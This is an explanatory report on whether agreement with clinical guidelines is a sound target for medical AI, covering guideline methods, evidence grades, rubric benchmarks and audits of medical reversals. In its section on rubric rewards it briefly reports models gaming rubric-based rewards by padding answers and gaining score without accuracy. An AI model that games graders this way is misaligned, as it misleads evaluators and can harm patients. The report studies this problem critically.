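# Guideline agreement as a target for medical AI, given the record of medical reversals

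## What guidelines, guideline agreement and medical reversals are

A clinical practice guideline is a set of recommendations for the care of a condition, usually published by a professional society or a health authority. Developers of medical AI rely heavily on guidelines. In *Position*, a critique of how the field trains and tests its systems, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) found guidelines in the training text of many medical language models and described tools that search and cite guidelines when a clinician asks about a patient. Researchers also use guidelines to grade an AI's advice, marking it right when it matches the recommendation. Whether that match is a good target depends largely on how often following the guideline helps the patient, and in some cases it has not.

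Compression stockings after a stroke are one such case. People who have just had a stroke can develop clots in the deep veins of the leg, and national stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent them, although trials in these patients were lacking. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) summarises a 2009 trial in which investigators assigned 1,265 patients to routine care plus stockings and 1,262 to routine care alone. Clots formed in 10% of the patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without, while adverse events occurred in 5% and 1%, respectively. An AI adviser that recommended stockings in 2008 would have agreed with the guidelines while exposing patients to a higher risk of adverse events, with no meaningful protection against clots.

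### How a committee makes a guideline

The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) have written joint guidelines since the 1980s. *2026 Methodology Manual and Policies of the ACC/AHA Joint Committee* (Otto, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A standing committee oversees roughly 20 topics and checks at least twice a year for new trial results on them. When it picks a topic for revision, it appoints a writing committee of cardiologists, other experts and at least one patient or lay representative. The writing committee breaks the topic into answerable questions, each specifying the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. Its members search the literature with a librarian's help, summarize the pivotal studies in evidence tables and draft recommendations from those tables.

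Outside reviewers then comment on the draft, and the writing committee debates it at a conference lasting a few days. After that, members without relevant industry ties vote anonymously on each recommendation. A recommendation needs the support of more than 75% of those voting; before the 2026 manual, the threshold was just over half. If a recommendation doesn't reach that majority in three rounds of voting, the committee deletes it along with its supporting text and publishes no minority report. Readers of the finished guideline therefore can't tell whether the committee was split on an omitted question or never considered it. Outside reviewers comment a second time, and then the writing committee, the standing committee and the governing bodies of both societies must all approve the document before publication.

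By contrast, the task force behind the *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline* on low back pain held seven online meetings over about six months. It settled its judgements about the evidence by discussion when possible and otherwise by a vote with a 60% threshold, and it recorded differing views.

Guidelines typically take years to write, and evidence that arrives after the cut-off has to wait for the next edition or update. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) gives an example. In 2021 the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) published a guideline that did not recommend SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drug, for heart failure patients whose hearts still pump a normal share of their blood with each beat. Very soon after the guideline's deadline, trials showed with high certainty that the drugs keep such patients out of hospital. The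 society's advice was still the 2021 text in February 2023. The ACC/AHA manual now has a section on surveillance after publication, meant to catch such evidence sooner.

### Two grades for every recommendation

Most guidelines give each recommendation two separate grades. The strength of the recommendation is how firmly the panel advises the action, and the level of evidence describes the studies behind that advice.

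Both schemes below give the most weight to randomised trials. In these trials, investigators assign treatment at random, so the groups start out alike and investigators can attribute a later difference to the treatment. In ordinary practice, doctors choose who gets the treatment, and they treat sicker patients differently from healthier ones. A drug that doctors reserve for the very ill can therefore look harmful in the records even if it helps. Epidemiologists call this distortion confounding by indication.

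In the ACC/AHA scheme, strength runs through "classes". Class 1 is a strong recommendation, for actions whose benefit far exceeds the risk. Class 2a is moderate and Class 2b weak. Class 3 covers advice against an action, either because it brings no benefit or because it does harm. Evidence has its own letters:

| Level | What stands behind the recommendation |
|---|---|
| A | More than one high-quality randomised trial, a pooled analysis of such trials, or trials that high-quality registry data corroborate |
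| B-R | Moderate-quality evidence from one or more randomised trials |
| B-NR | Moderate-quality evidence from well-designed studies without randomisation |
| C-LD | Limited data: studies with flaws of design or execution |
| C-EO | Expert opinion: a consensus that rests on clinical experience |

The main alternative is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which over 110 guideline organisations endorse. Its users rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Under the current rules, in *Core GRADE 4* (2025), randomised trials start at high and other studies of treatments start at low. Panels then mark the evidence down for problems such as bias or imprecision, or consider marking it up when a well-conducted non-randomised study finds a very large effect. Recommendations have only two grades of strength, strong and conditional (or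 weak). *Core GRADE 7* (2025) reserves strong recommendations for cases where the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad. Lima and colleagues explain that clinicians should expect nearly every well-informed patient to choose the same option after a strong recommendation. After a weak one, they should expect most to choose it and a minority, with different values, to refuse.

Because the two grades are separate, a panel can give firm advice on thin evidence. Nothing in the ACC/AHA scheme rules out a Class 1 recommendation at Level C-EO, though the manual tells committees to avoid relying on clinical experience alone wherever they can. Sometimes the combination is sensible. Nobody is likely to run a trial on whether doctors should look for reversible causes in a patient with a dangerous heart rhythm. GRADE's authors name five situations in which strong advice on weak evidence can be justified:

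- a treatment may help in a life-threatening condition;
- two options seem equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper;
- the benefit is doubtful and the harm is certain;
- two options are known to work equally well, and one may be riskier or costlier;
- the treatment might do catastrophic harm.

Avian influenza is one of the life-threatening conditions, and the World Health Organization strongly recommended the antiviral oseltamivir for it. The evidence was indirect, from seasonal flu, but many people who caught avian influenza died and there was no good alternative.

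Panels often use this latitude. Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, reviewed eight Irish national guidelines and counted 151 strong recommendations. Of these, 78 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty and 18 on no studies at all, a total of 96. Half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, where trials are scarce, so the proportion is probably higher than in medicine at large. None of the eight guidelines cited any of GRADE's five situations as a justification. Chong and colleagues tried to find one that fit each of the 78 recommendations, but could not for 23, which mostly concerned local procedural matters such as which organisation should be responsible for a task.

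Cardiology has more trials than most fields, but its guidelines also have a gap between the strength of recommendations and the quality of evidence. Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, reviewed 76 European and American guidelines from 2013 to 2024. They counted 5,338 Class I recommendations (the older numbering for Class 1) and 1,535 recommendations of any class at Level A. Even if every Level A recommendation were also Class I, about 71% of the Class I recommendations would rest on weaker evidence than Level A. Level C accounted for 46% of all recommendations and about 35% of those in the American guidelines. Gomes and colleagues label all of Level C "expert opinion", which is inaccurate for the American guidelines, where Level C also includes limited data from studies.

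An AI usually gets the same score for matching a Class 1, Level A recommendation as for matching a Class 1, Level C-EO recommendation.

### Guideline concordance

Guideline concordance, or adherence, is the degree to which a decision or a piece of advice matches what a named guideline recommends. At its simplest it is a share:

concordance = (decisions about eligible patients that match the recommendation) ÷ (all decisions about eligible patients)

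A patient is "eligible" if the recommendation applies to them. Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies across specialties that generally found doctors' concordance with guidelines to be around 55% to 60%.

Using the formula requires choosing a guideline, an edition, and which patients are eligible, so it is less objective than it looks. For example, an invented clinic has 100 adults. Forty have a systolic blood pressure (the upper number) of 140 or more, thirty are between 130 and 139, and thirty are below 130. An AI adviser recommends a drug to everyone at 140 or above and to nobody else. The societies in the table are also invented.

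| Yardstick | Eligible patients | Matches | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A, old edition: drug from 140 | all 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Society A, new edition: drug from 130 | all 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Society B: drug from 140, or from 130 in the 10 patients of the middle group who have diabetes | all 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Society A, new edition | only the 70 who should get a drug | 40 | 57% |
| Society A, new edition | the same 70, less 20 frail patients from the middle group | 50 − 10 = 40 | 80% |

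The adviser's score falls from 100% to 57%, even though its advice and the health of everyone in the clinic stay the same. Scores on real tests can fall in the same way. *A Multidimensional Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* graded language models against the 2024 ESC hypertension guideline and gave no credit for outdated blood-pressure targets, so an answer that matched an earlier edition could lose the mark.

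Some studies use expert ratings instead of the share. In *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, five gynaecologists rated each AI answer about papillomavirus infection from 1 to 5 for guideline concordance, and rated accuracy and safety separately. Other studies measure agreement with expert consensus, which is the majority or agreed judgement of clinicians, whether or not a guideline records it. In *Artificial intelligence advancements for orthopaedic clinical reasoning*, an AI scored a point when it picked the answer most popular among clinicians on a question website, but the researchers warned that the most popular answer might be poor.

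### Process, surrogate and outcome

Concordance is a process measure, which records whether someone took a recommended step, regardless of what happened to the patient afterwards. Another example is the share of stroke patients wearing compression stockings. A patient outcome is what happens to the person, such as death, recovery, another stroke, or a better or worse quality of life.

Surrogate endpoints are laboratory values or other signs that stand in for an outcome. Researchers like them because a trial that tracks blood sugar or oxygen levels can be much shorter and smaller than one that waits for deaths. Lima and colleagues distinguish surrogates from outcomes that matter to patients by asking whether a patient would accept a treatment with harms and burdens if the measure were the only thing to improve. Few people would put up with side effects for a higher cardiac output that neither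 lengthened their lives nor made them feel better, so cardiac output is a surrogate. Breathlessness is not, because patients would accept such a treatment to relieve it.

### Medical reversal and its near neighbours

A medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. The lesser standard is often to do less or to wait. For example, professional bodies in the United States and Britain supported immediate delivery for women whose waters broke early, from 34 weeks of pregnancy, because they feared infection in the newborn. A trial compared this with watchful waiting and found infection in 2% of babies after immediate delivery and 3% after waiting, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The babies whose mothers waited also had less trouble breathing.

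Herrera-Perez and colleagues used explicit rules to compile 396 reversals from three leading journals. They counted a practice as established if doctors used it regularly outside research, and as novel if it existed only in trials. The failure of a novel treatment did not count as a reversal. They counted a trial as negative if it missed its main endpoint, or if it measured an outcome such as survival or quality of life and did not show the practice to be statistically superior. They then looked for a systematic review of the same question and removed any reversal that the review refuted.

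A treatment is replaced, rather than reversed, when it works but a better one becomes available. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* gives the example of tenecteplase, which replaced alteplase as a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks because it was superior. The review's example of a reversal is the use of encainide, flecainide and moricizine to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, a practice that proved ineffective or harmful. The extra heartbeats were a surrogate for the outcomes that mattered to patients.

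A recommendation reversal occurs when a later edition of a guideline advises against what an earlier edition advised. A trial may be the cause, but a committee can also change its mind after rereading old studies. A trial can also overturn a practice years before any committee revises the guideline.

Reversals are hardest to distinguish from inconclusive trials. Herrera-Perez and colleagues set a trial aside as inconclusive if it showed neither clear benefit nor clear harm, for instance longer survival without better functioning after a stroke, or if it stopped early for reasons other than futility or adverse events. But a trial that fails to show a benefit hasn't necessarily shown that there is none. Their list of reversals includes a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties, in which the relative risk of dying from breast cancer was 0.83 with screening. The 95% confidence interval,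 the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.66 to 1.04, which includes both no effect and a third fewer deaths from breast cancer. The stockings trial is stronger evidence of a reversal, since it found nearly identical clot rates and more adverse events with stockings.

### Four things an AI could aim at

Developers have at least four candidates for what medical AI should match.

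A system scored against current guidelines earns credit for giving the advice in force at the time, as in the hypertension study. For a stroke patient in 2008, that meant recommending compression stockings.

**Expert agreement** means matching what most clinicians would do, or what a particular group of them decided. Cancer researchers often compare an AI's plan with that of a tumour board, a group of specialists who decide a patient's treatment together. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of such comparisons, notes that boards sometimes overrule guideline-based advice because of the patient's other illnesses, past side effects or wishes, none of which the AI was given.

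Kaul and Khurshid argue for **patient outcomes** as the target. They mean what happened to real patients, recorded together with the treatment those patients received. The data can come from randomised trials or medical records. For the stockings question, a developer would have needed to know who wore stockings, who developed clots and why doctors chose stockings for some patients and not others.

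A system that uses **graded evidence** reports what the studies found and how certain the finding is, and its advice is only as firm as that certainty allows. For example, a World Health Organization summary on the drug baricitinib for severe COVID-19 lists 110 deaths per 1,000 patients with the drug and 130 without it, at high certainty. A similar summary for stockings in 2008 would have recorded that trials in acute stroke were lacking.

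## How medical AI is trained and graded against guidelines and expert opinion

Guidelines and expert opinion can affect how a medical AI answers or is graded in four ways: through the text it learns from, the documents it looks up to answer a question, the scores that reward its answers during training, and the benchmarks researchers use to compare finished systems. Text can influence a model's answers without anyone making agreement with guidelines or experts the goal, but rewards and benchmarks require someone to decide in advance which answers are correct.

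### Training text

Kaul and Khurshid tabulated the training data of 20 medical models from 2023 onwards. Sixteen are language models, and 14 of these had guidelines in their training text, either because the developers listed them or because a large web crawl would have included them. None of the 16 had records that pair a patient's treatment with what happened to the patient afterwards. Many learned from real notes and scans, but a hospital note that mentions compression stockings may end before anyone knows whether a clot formed. The other four models did have treatments paired with outcomes. They are much smaller and learn from sequences of events in health records instead of from language. Kaul and Khurshid point out that doctors spend years of residency watching what happens to patients after treatment, although even a doctor never sees how the same patient would have fared without the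 treatment.

Having guidelines in the training text doesn't guarantee advice that follows them. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs’ Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, by Tan, Dai and colleagues, introduces a test called CPGBench. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines from nine countries or regions and two international organisations, generated a conversation for each recommendation and ran eight leading models. Depending on the model, the answers correctly detected 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations but adhered to only 21.8% to 63.2%. The models could name the right guideline for 3.6% to 29.7%.

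Tan and colleagues treat the gap between detection and adherence as a safety problem. How serious it is depends on which recommendations the models failed to follow. CPGBench records the strength and level of evidence of its recommendations, so a developer could count failures to follow trial-backed recommendations separately from failures to follow expert opinion.

### Looking up guidelines at answer time

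Developers can get closer agreement with guidelines by having a system search for them before it answers. AMIE, a research system from Google, has a planning component that searches only clinical guidelines and cites them in its treatment plans. OpenEvidence and ChatGPT for Healthcare, two tools for clinicians, also cite guidelines and similar documents. Citations make advice easier to check, since a clinician can see which guideline it came from and how old that guideline is. It is less clear that specialised tools give better answers. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) describes a heated debate over a study in which general-purpose models outperformed OpenEvidence, and calls the effect on real patient outcomes the more critical question.

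Kaul and Khurshid tested OpenEvidence on a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, an irregular heart rhythm and high blood pressure. Her feet were swollen, she walked unsteadily and she often missed her pills. A recent scan showed that her heart was pumping less well than before. One of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling. She was taking another, furosemide, to drain the fluid, and it was making her low potassium worse. Doctors call this a prescribing cascade, in which they mistake a drug's side effect for a disease and prescribe another drug to treat it.

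Her physician traced the cascade back to its start, replaced diltiazem with losartan, reduced the furosemide and switched her twice-daily metoprolol to a once-daily form. This successfully treated both the heart condition and the swelling. OpenEvidence's plan, which it labelled "guideline-directed", increased the furosemide, added spironolactone and an SGLT2 inhibitor, and did not try to reduce the number of pills. ChatGPT for Healthcare and a sister product, ChatGPT for Clinicians, also missed the cascade, though both identified the missed doses as important.

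This is one case, chosen by critics of guideline-based AI, and nobody knows how the patient would have done on OpenEvidence's plan, which did address her weakened heart as guidelines advise. But the cause of the error probably isn't unique to her. Guidelines mostly cover how to treat a patient's current condition, while correcting a cascade requires working out which drug came first and then stopping one.

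Kaul and Khurshid also write that in the United States, following a guideline can help clear a doctor of malpractice, but departing from one doesn't in itself show malpractice. Advice that stays close to guidelines is therefore easy to defend, even when different advice would suit the patient better.

Checking medical AI only against guidelines can miss problems that experts would find. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed a language model's recommendations on breathing support for 20 cases. The recommendations matched the relevant guidelines in 95% of cases, but the physicians agreed with only 65%. They found clinically significant mistakes in the model's explanation in three cases and important omissions in six.

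### Rubric scores as rewards

Reinforcement learning can make agreement a direct goal of training. The developer gives a model a medical question and has it write several answers. A second model, the judge, scores each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Training then makes the first model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones.

Many researchers take their rubrics from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians developed. Some criteria earn points and others carry penalties:

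score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ (all the points an answer could earn)

OpenAI built HealthBench as a test, but researchers have also used it for training. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), researchers trained open Qwen3 models on 4,000 of its conversations, with a larger Qwen3 model as the judge, and kept the other 1,000 for testing. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) introduced Shanzhi-M1, a dedicated medical model also trained on rubric rewards. Its developers used HealthBench only for testing. They describe the benchmark's criteria as aligned with authoritative clinical guidelines and present that as a strength.

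A judge that works through a rubric can easily miss an error the rubric doesn't list. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single clinical errors into otherwise unchanged answers and scored both versions on HealthBench and two similar benchmarks. The scores often stayed the same. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold dosing error scored about as well as the safe original. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers per answer, and in 80.3% of reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's management. If developers use such scores as rewards, training won't discourage errors that don't lower the score. Farrow and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which optimising for rubric rewards made answers more complete but less factually accurate.

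### What benchmarks treat as the truth

In an audit, Kaul and Khurshid measured how often an evaluation's answer key comes from guidelines or human opinion. They started with a systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, of which 789 nominally concerned treatment. Of those 789, 702 (89%) used guidelines or human opinion as the truth. Among all 4,609, they found only 16 reusable treatment benchmarks that involved real outcomes.

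Some benchmark developers check answers against drug labels, the official documents on a drug's approved uses and risks. Labels leave out off-label use, which is common in medicine. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a question about a real patient whose pancreatitis resolved on ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, outside its approved use. They then had Google's Gemini check the answers against the label, as the developers of one benchmark had done. Gemini accepted the wrong answer, that the drug was ineffective. When Kaul and Khurshid attached the published case report, Gemini chose the right answer, that the drug was effective but with low certainty, which showed that it could reason about the case and that the label was a poor reference for grading it.

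HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench, has 525 conversations that medical professionals began and 1,135 grading criteria that clinicians set. Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time in practice, so Kaul and Khurshid suspect that clinicians rely on documents when they write a rubric and leave out much of what they know from experience.

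That comparison is loose because one figure is the share of criteria with a written source and the other is the share of decisions that match a recommendation. A clinician can also write a criterion from experience that happens to be in a guideline. Even so, only about one clinical criterion in seven went beyond what such documents already contained.

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to decide whether each answer meets the criteria. OpenAI found that the model had "clinician-level agreement". Kaul and Khurshid reanalysed 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether an answer was factually accurate.

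| GPT-4.1's label | Both clinicians: accurate | Clinicians split | Both clinicians: not accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| Not accurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |

The two clinicians gave the same label in 3,847 cases (75.4%). GPT-4.1 matched an individual clinician's label 78.5% of the time, slightly more often than the clinicians matched each other. But nobody had independently established which answers were accurate.

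The same rate of agreement is possible whether GPT-4.1 is often wrong or always right. If the shared label is correct in the 3,380 cases where all three agreed, and GPT-4.1 is wrong in all the others, then GPT-4.1 is right 66.2% of the time and the clinicians 87.7%. If GPT-4.1 is instead right every time, the clinicians are right 78.5% of the time.

Neither extreme is likely. Kaul and Khurshid don't estimate how often GPT-4.1 is wrong, but they argue that agreement alone can't narrow the range. The table also shows that raw agreement can mean little. Clinicians called most answers accurate, so a grader that called every answer accurate would have matched an individual clinician 78.8% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4.1 did. A better statistic can correct for this imbalance, but it would still measure agreement.

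### A benchmark built from BMJ Best Practice

BMJ Best Practice is a reference work for clinicians that summarises evidence and guidelines for each condition and gives expert opinion where evidence is scarce. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, turned 436 of its entries into a benchmark at Google. Their pipeline has four steps:

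1. A Gemini model reads an entry and extracts its diagnoses, tests and complications. It turns the treatment advice into a decision tree. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, one branch sends an unstable patient for an electric shock to reset the heart, while another gives a stable patient drugs to control the heart rate and prevent clots.
2. Automatic rules and further model checks compare the extracted material with the entry. They flag any clinical logic that the entry doesn't contain, even if it is true.
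3. The model writes patient cases for each item or branch, including atypical and borderline ones, each with an open question and grading criteria.
4. Another check compares the cases with the entry and regenerates those that don't match.

This produced 32,621 cases from the American entries. The researchers drew 3,200 for the main benchmark and 200 for a study with physicians. A Gemini model grades each plan on a four-point scale:

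| Score | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Adherent or acceptable | The recommended plan or a suitable alternative, such as a similar drug |
| 3 | Minor deviation | A safe but imperfect plan, such as one that leaves out routine monitoring |
| 2 | Moderate deviation | An important omission or poorer choice that carries no immediate risk of severe harm |
| 1 | Major deviation | A contraindicated treatment, a dangerous dose or a missed sign of a life-threatening illness |

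Adherence is the share of plans that score 4. The grader gave the same score as physicians on 178 of 200 AI-written plans. The physicians judged only one of those plans a major deviation, so the comparison is a weak test of whether the grader catches dangerous advice. Without outside help, adherence on the main benchmark ranged from 71.6% for the weakest of seven Gemini models to 83.1% for the strongest. The strongest reached 96.2% when the researchers gave it the relevant extract from the source.

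In the physician study, nine primary care physicians split the 200 cases. They wrote a plan for each case, using ordinary references if they wished, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise the plan. Adherence rose from 50.5% to 70.0% overall, and from 30.2% to 60.4% on specialist cases. The grader scored 51 plans higher after revision and six lower.

Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge several reasons why this 20-point gain may not mean that care improved by as much. More than half of the cases involved hospital or specialist work outside the physicians' usual practice, and doctors tend to write short notes that leave out routine steps. No comparison group revised its plans without AI, so some of the gain may come from physicians reviewing their plans a second time. Gemini models also extracted the criteria, wrote the cases, gave the advice and graded the plans, which may have favoured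 plans in Gemini's style. The cases were synthetic, so the study couldn't measure patient outcomes.

### The case for a shared standard

Despite these limits, the makers have a reasonable case for grading against guidance. Experts who write every test case by hand can't cover all the branches of care for hundreds of conditions, and their cases go out of date. With an automated pipeline, researchers can generate new cases whenever an entry changes, as Google's team did for 140 recently updated topics. They can also write separate answer keys for different regions. The models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on American cases than on matched international ones, and researchers would have missed this weakness if they had used only American answers.

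Written guidance also gives a grader specific facts to check. Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics separated correct answers from false ones mainly through criteria that check such facts. When they removed these criteria from one set of rubrics, the share of difficult pairs in which the correct and false answers tied rose from 3.6% to 39%. Vague criteria on relevance or completeness helped little. Outcome data could provide facts too, but nobody has run a trial for most of the small choices in a management plan.

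But however often the pipeline runs, it can't correct advice that the editors haven't changed. BMJ's licence also stops Google from releasing the cases, so other researchers can use the method but not the test itself. Bergamaschi and colleagues call strict adherence to guidelines an imperfect proxy for quality, since good care often means departing from them for patients with several illnesses, limited resources or different preferences.

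### Whether rubrics favor more care

Bergamaschi and colleagues also warn that rubrics like theirs penalise omissions more than extra tests or referrals. A doctor has to weigh the cost of each test, but a model can list as many as it can generate without doing so.

A hypothetical rubric for treating a healthy adult with a cold might give 5 points for advice on rest, 5 for explaining when to come back and 3 for asking about asthma, and deduct 5 for prescribing antibiotics. A short plan that covers rest and when to return scores 10 out of 13, or 77%. A longer plan also asks about asthma, then orders a blood panel and refers the patient to a lung specialist. It scores 100% because the rubric has no criterion for blood tests or referrals. A 4-point penalty for needless blood tests would lower the longer plan's score to 69%, below the short plan's.

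Real rubrics contain penalties, but fewer than rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria as requiring something to be present and 22.5% as requiring something to be absent. The model in its experiments already avoided most of the penalised content, so it could gain more points by adding material than by removing it.

Doctors score poorly on long checklists. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case. Physicians from leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded their answers, which met an average of 10.2 criteria, or 34%. Eleven AI models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on the full benchmark, even though the AI grader that scored them was chosen for its strictness. The physicians may have missed things that patients needed,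 and they may also have left out points that a sensible doctor wouldn't bother to write down. A checklist with equal weights doesn't distinguish between these omissions.

A 2026 study in *NEJM AI* measured how much care AI systems recommend without a checklist. Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel and colleagues gave the systems 200 real notes from American outpatient and emergency visits, asked for care plans and priced them at Medicare rates. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) reports an average of $314 a visit for the AI plans and $97 for the physicians' own. Extra tests and specialist referrals contributed about equally to the difference. Systems built for medicine recommended no less care than general ones.

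Much of the extra testing came at the 66.5% of visits where the physician had ordered no tests. According to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), the systems added tests at 45% to 79% of those visits, often a standard set of blood tests. Asking the models to be cost-conscious narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Some of the additional care may have been worthwhile. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included orders the physician had omitted. The physician's plan is only an expert's opinion, and comparing costs can't show which plan would have left patients healthier.

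The study also doesn't show that rubrics caused the excess. Models might order more tests because they can't examine the patient, or because their training text describes every test that could be relevant. A direct experiment would compare the same model's orders before and after rubric training, with and without penalties for unnecessary tests. Swan (2026), in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, reports on a study in which models recognised unnecessary tests when asked to, but had difficulty when medical experts disagreed.

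## Trials that tested established practices, and how many failed

A benchmark built from guidelines rewards an AI for recommending standard care, so its value depends partly on how well standard care performs when researchers test it. Vinay Prasad, an American cancer doctor, and several groups of colleagues have audited medical journals for such tests. They go through a journal's original articles over a span of years, pick out those that tested a practice already in use, and count how many of those practices failed. Prasad worked on all three audits below, so they aren't independent checks on one another.

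### Three audits

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested an existing one. The team classed 146 as reversals and 138 as reaffirmations, in which the existing practice beat a lesser treatment. The remaining 79 were inconclusive.

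Herrera-Perez and colleagues covered the same journal from 2011 to 2017, and *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017. They counted only randomised trials and found 3,017. They set aside 1,373 trials of novel practices and 1,229 in which an established practice succeeded or the result was inconclusive. That left 415 possible reversals. Systematic reviews refuted 19 of them, leaving 396.

In *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (2021), Haslam, Gill and colleagues reviewed 1,542 randomised trials published in three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. They found 68 possible reversals and dropped four that later reviews refuted, leaving 64. Doctors had used the median practice for at least nine years before a trial contradicted it, and had used one practice for 50 years.

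The percentages in the two later audits are hard to compare with the first. Herrera-Perez and colleagues report that 13% of randomised trials were reversals, and Haslam and colleagues report 4%, but both include trials of novel treatments, which can't be reversals by definition. A fairer rate leaves those out:

reversal rate = reversals ÷ tests of established practice

| Audit | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Rate |
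|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, one general journal | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three general journals | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues, three cancer journals | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Removing refuted reversals lowers the second rate only from 25% to 24%, so it explains little of the spread. A stricter count would include only reversals that a systematic review confirmed. Herrera-Perez and colleagues had 209, or 13% of their tests of established practice, and Haslam and colleagues had 20, or 4%. This count is probably too strict, because nobody had published a review for 41 of the 64 cancer reversals.

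### Why these rates don't describe medicine as a whole

Researchers mostly test practices that somebody already doubts, so the first audit doesn't show that 40% of medicine is wrong. Many of the most secure treatments are never counted because no ethics committee would, for example, let researchers withhold antibiotics from patients with bacterial meningitis to see whether the drugs work.

Journals then choose which trials to publish. In the first audit, 756 of the 981 articles on new practices (77%) reported that the new practice beat standard care, while only 38% of the articles on existing practices reaffirmed them. Editors' choices may account for part of that gap, because a trial that supports what doctors already do is less exciting than one showing that a new treatment works or an old one fails. Herrera-Perez and colleagues accept that editors' decisions could have affected their list.

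Reversals can also be missed because trials go unpublished or are never run. Haslam and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of negative trials are never published. Companies also have little reason to test a product that is already selling. Industry alone funded 9% of the trials behind Herrera-Perez's 396 reversals, although it funded 35% to 49% of the trials on a large public register over a similar period.

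The coding also involves judgement. In the master's thesis *Evidence Reversal*, Qureshi (2017) recoded the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2000 to 2016 and classed 331 of 611 trials of established practice (54%) as reversals, against Prasad's 40% for much the same material. One reason for the difference is that Qureshi had no inconclusive category. If Prasad and colleagues had left out their 79 inconclusive articles, their rate would have been 51%. Qureshi also defined reversal more broadly, including 52 trials where a practice turned out better than doctors had believed. If those 52 are not counted as reversals, the thesis's rate falls to 46%.

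Qureshi and a second coder sometimes disagreed even on the first step, deciding whether a practice was new or established. Their kappa was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The number of failures also depends on statistical power, the probability that a trial detects a benefit that exists. Suppose researchers test 100 practices, of which 60 work, in trials with 80% power. They will miss the benefit in 12 of the 60. Of the 40 useless practices, 39 will fail and one will pass by luck. An auditor would count 51 "reversals", but 12 of them, nearly a quarter, would be practices that work.

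Many real trials have less power than that. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list the sleeping pill zopiclone as a reversal based on a trial in which 16 older adults took the drug and 12 took a placebo. A trial that small has 80% power only to detect a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, which is a very large effect for any sleep treatment. The systematic review they also cite compared such pills with cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, and found the therapy better. That is a good reason to offer the therapy first, but it doesn't show that the pill is no better than a placebo.

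### How many of the practices guidelines had recommended

For guideline-based AI, the most useful figure would be the share of reversed practices that a guideline had recommended. Neither of the two later audits reports this share. Both counted a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or if its use outside trials was documented, and they didn't report the two groups separately.

Before publication, the referees of the 2019 audit asked whether the definition was too permissive, and said the list would be more compelling if the researchers could show that guidelines had recommended the practices. Herrera-Perez and colleagues called this "a fair point" and replied that use of the practices could range from slight to nearly universal. Measuring it would have meant searching insurance or hospital databases for every practice, which they left for later work. Haslam and colleagues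 similarly acknowledge that some of the recommendations in cancer care were strong and others weak, that they couldn't record which, and that not all the practices were widely used.

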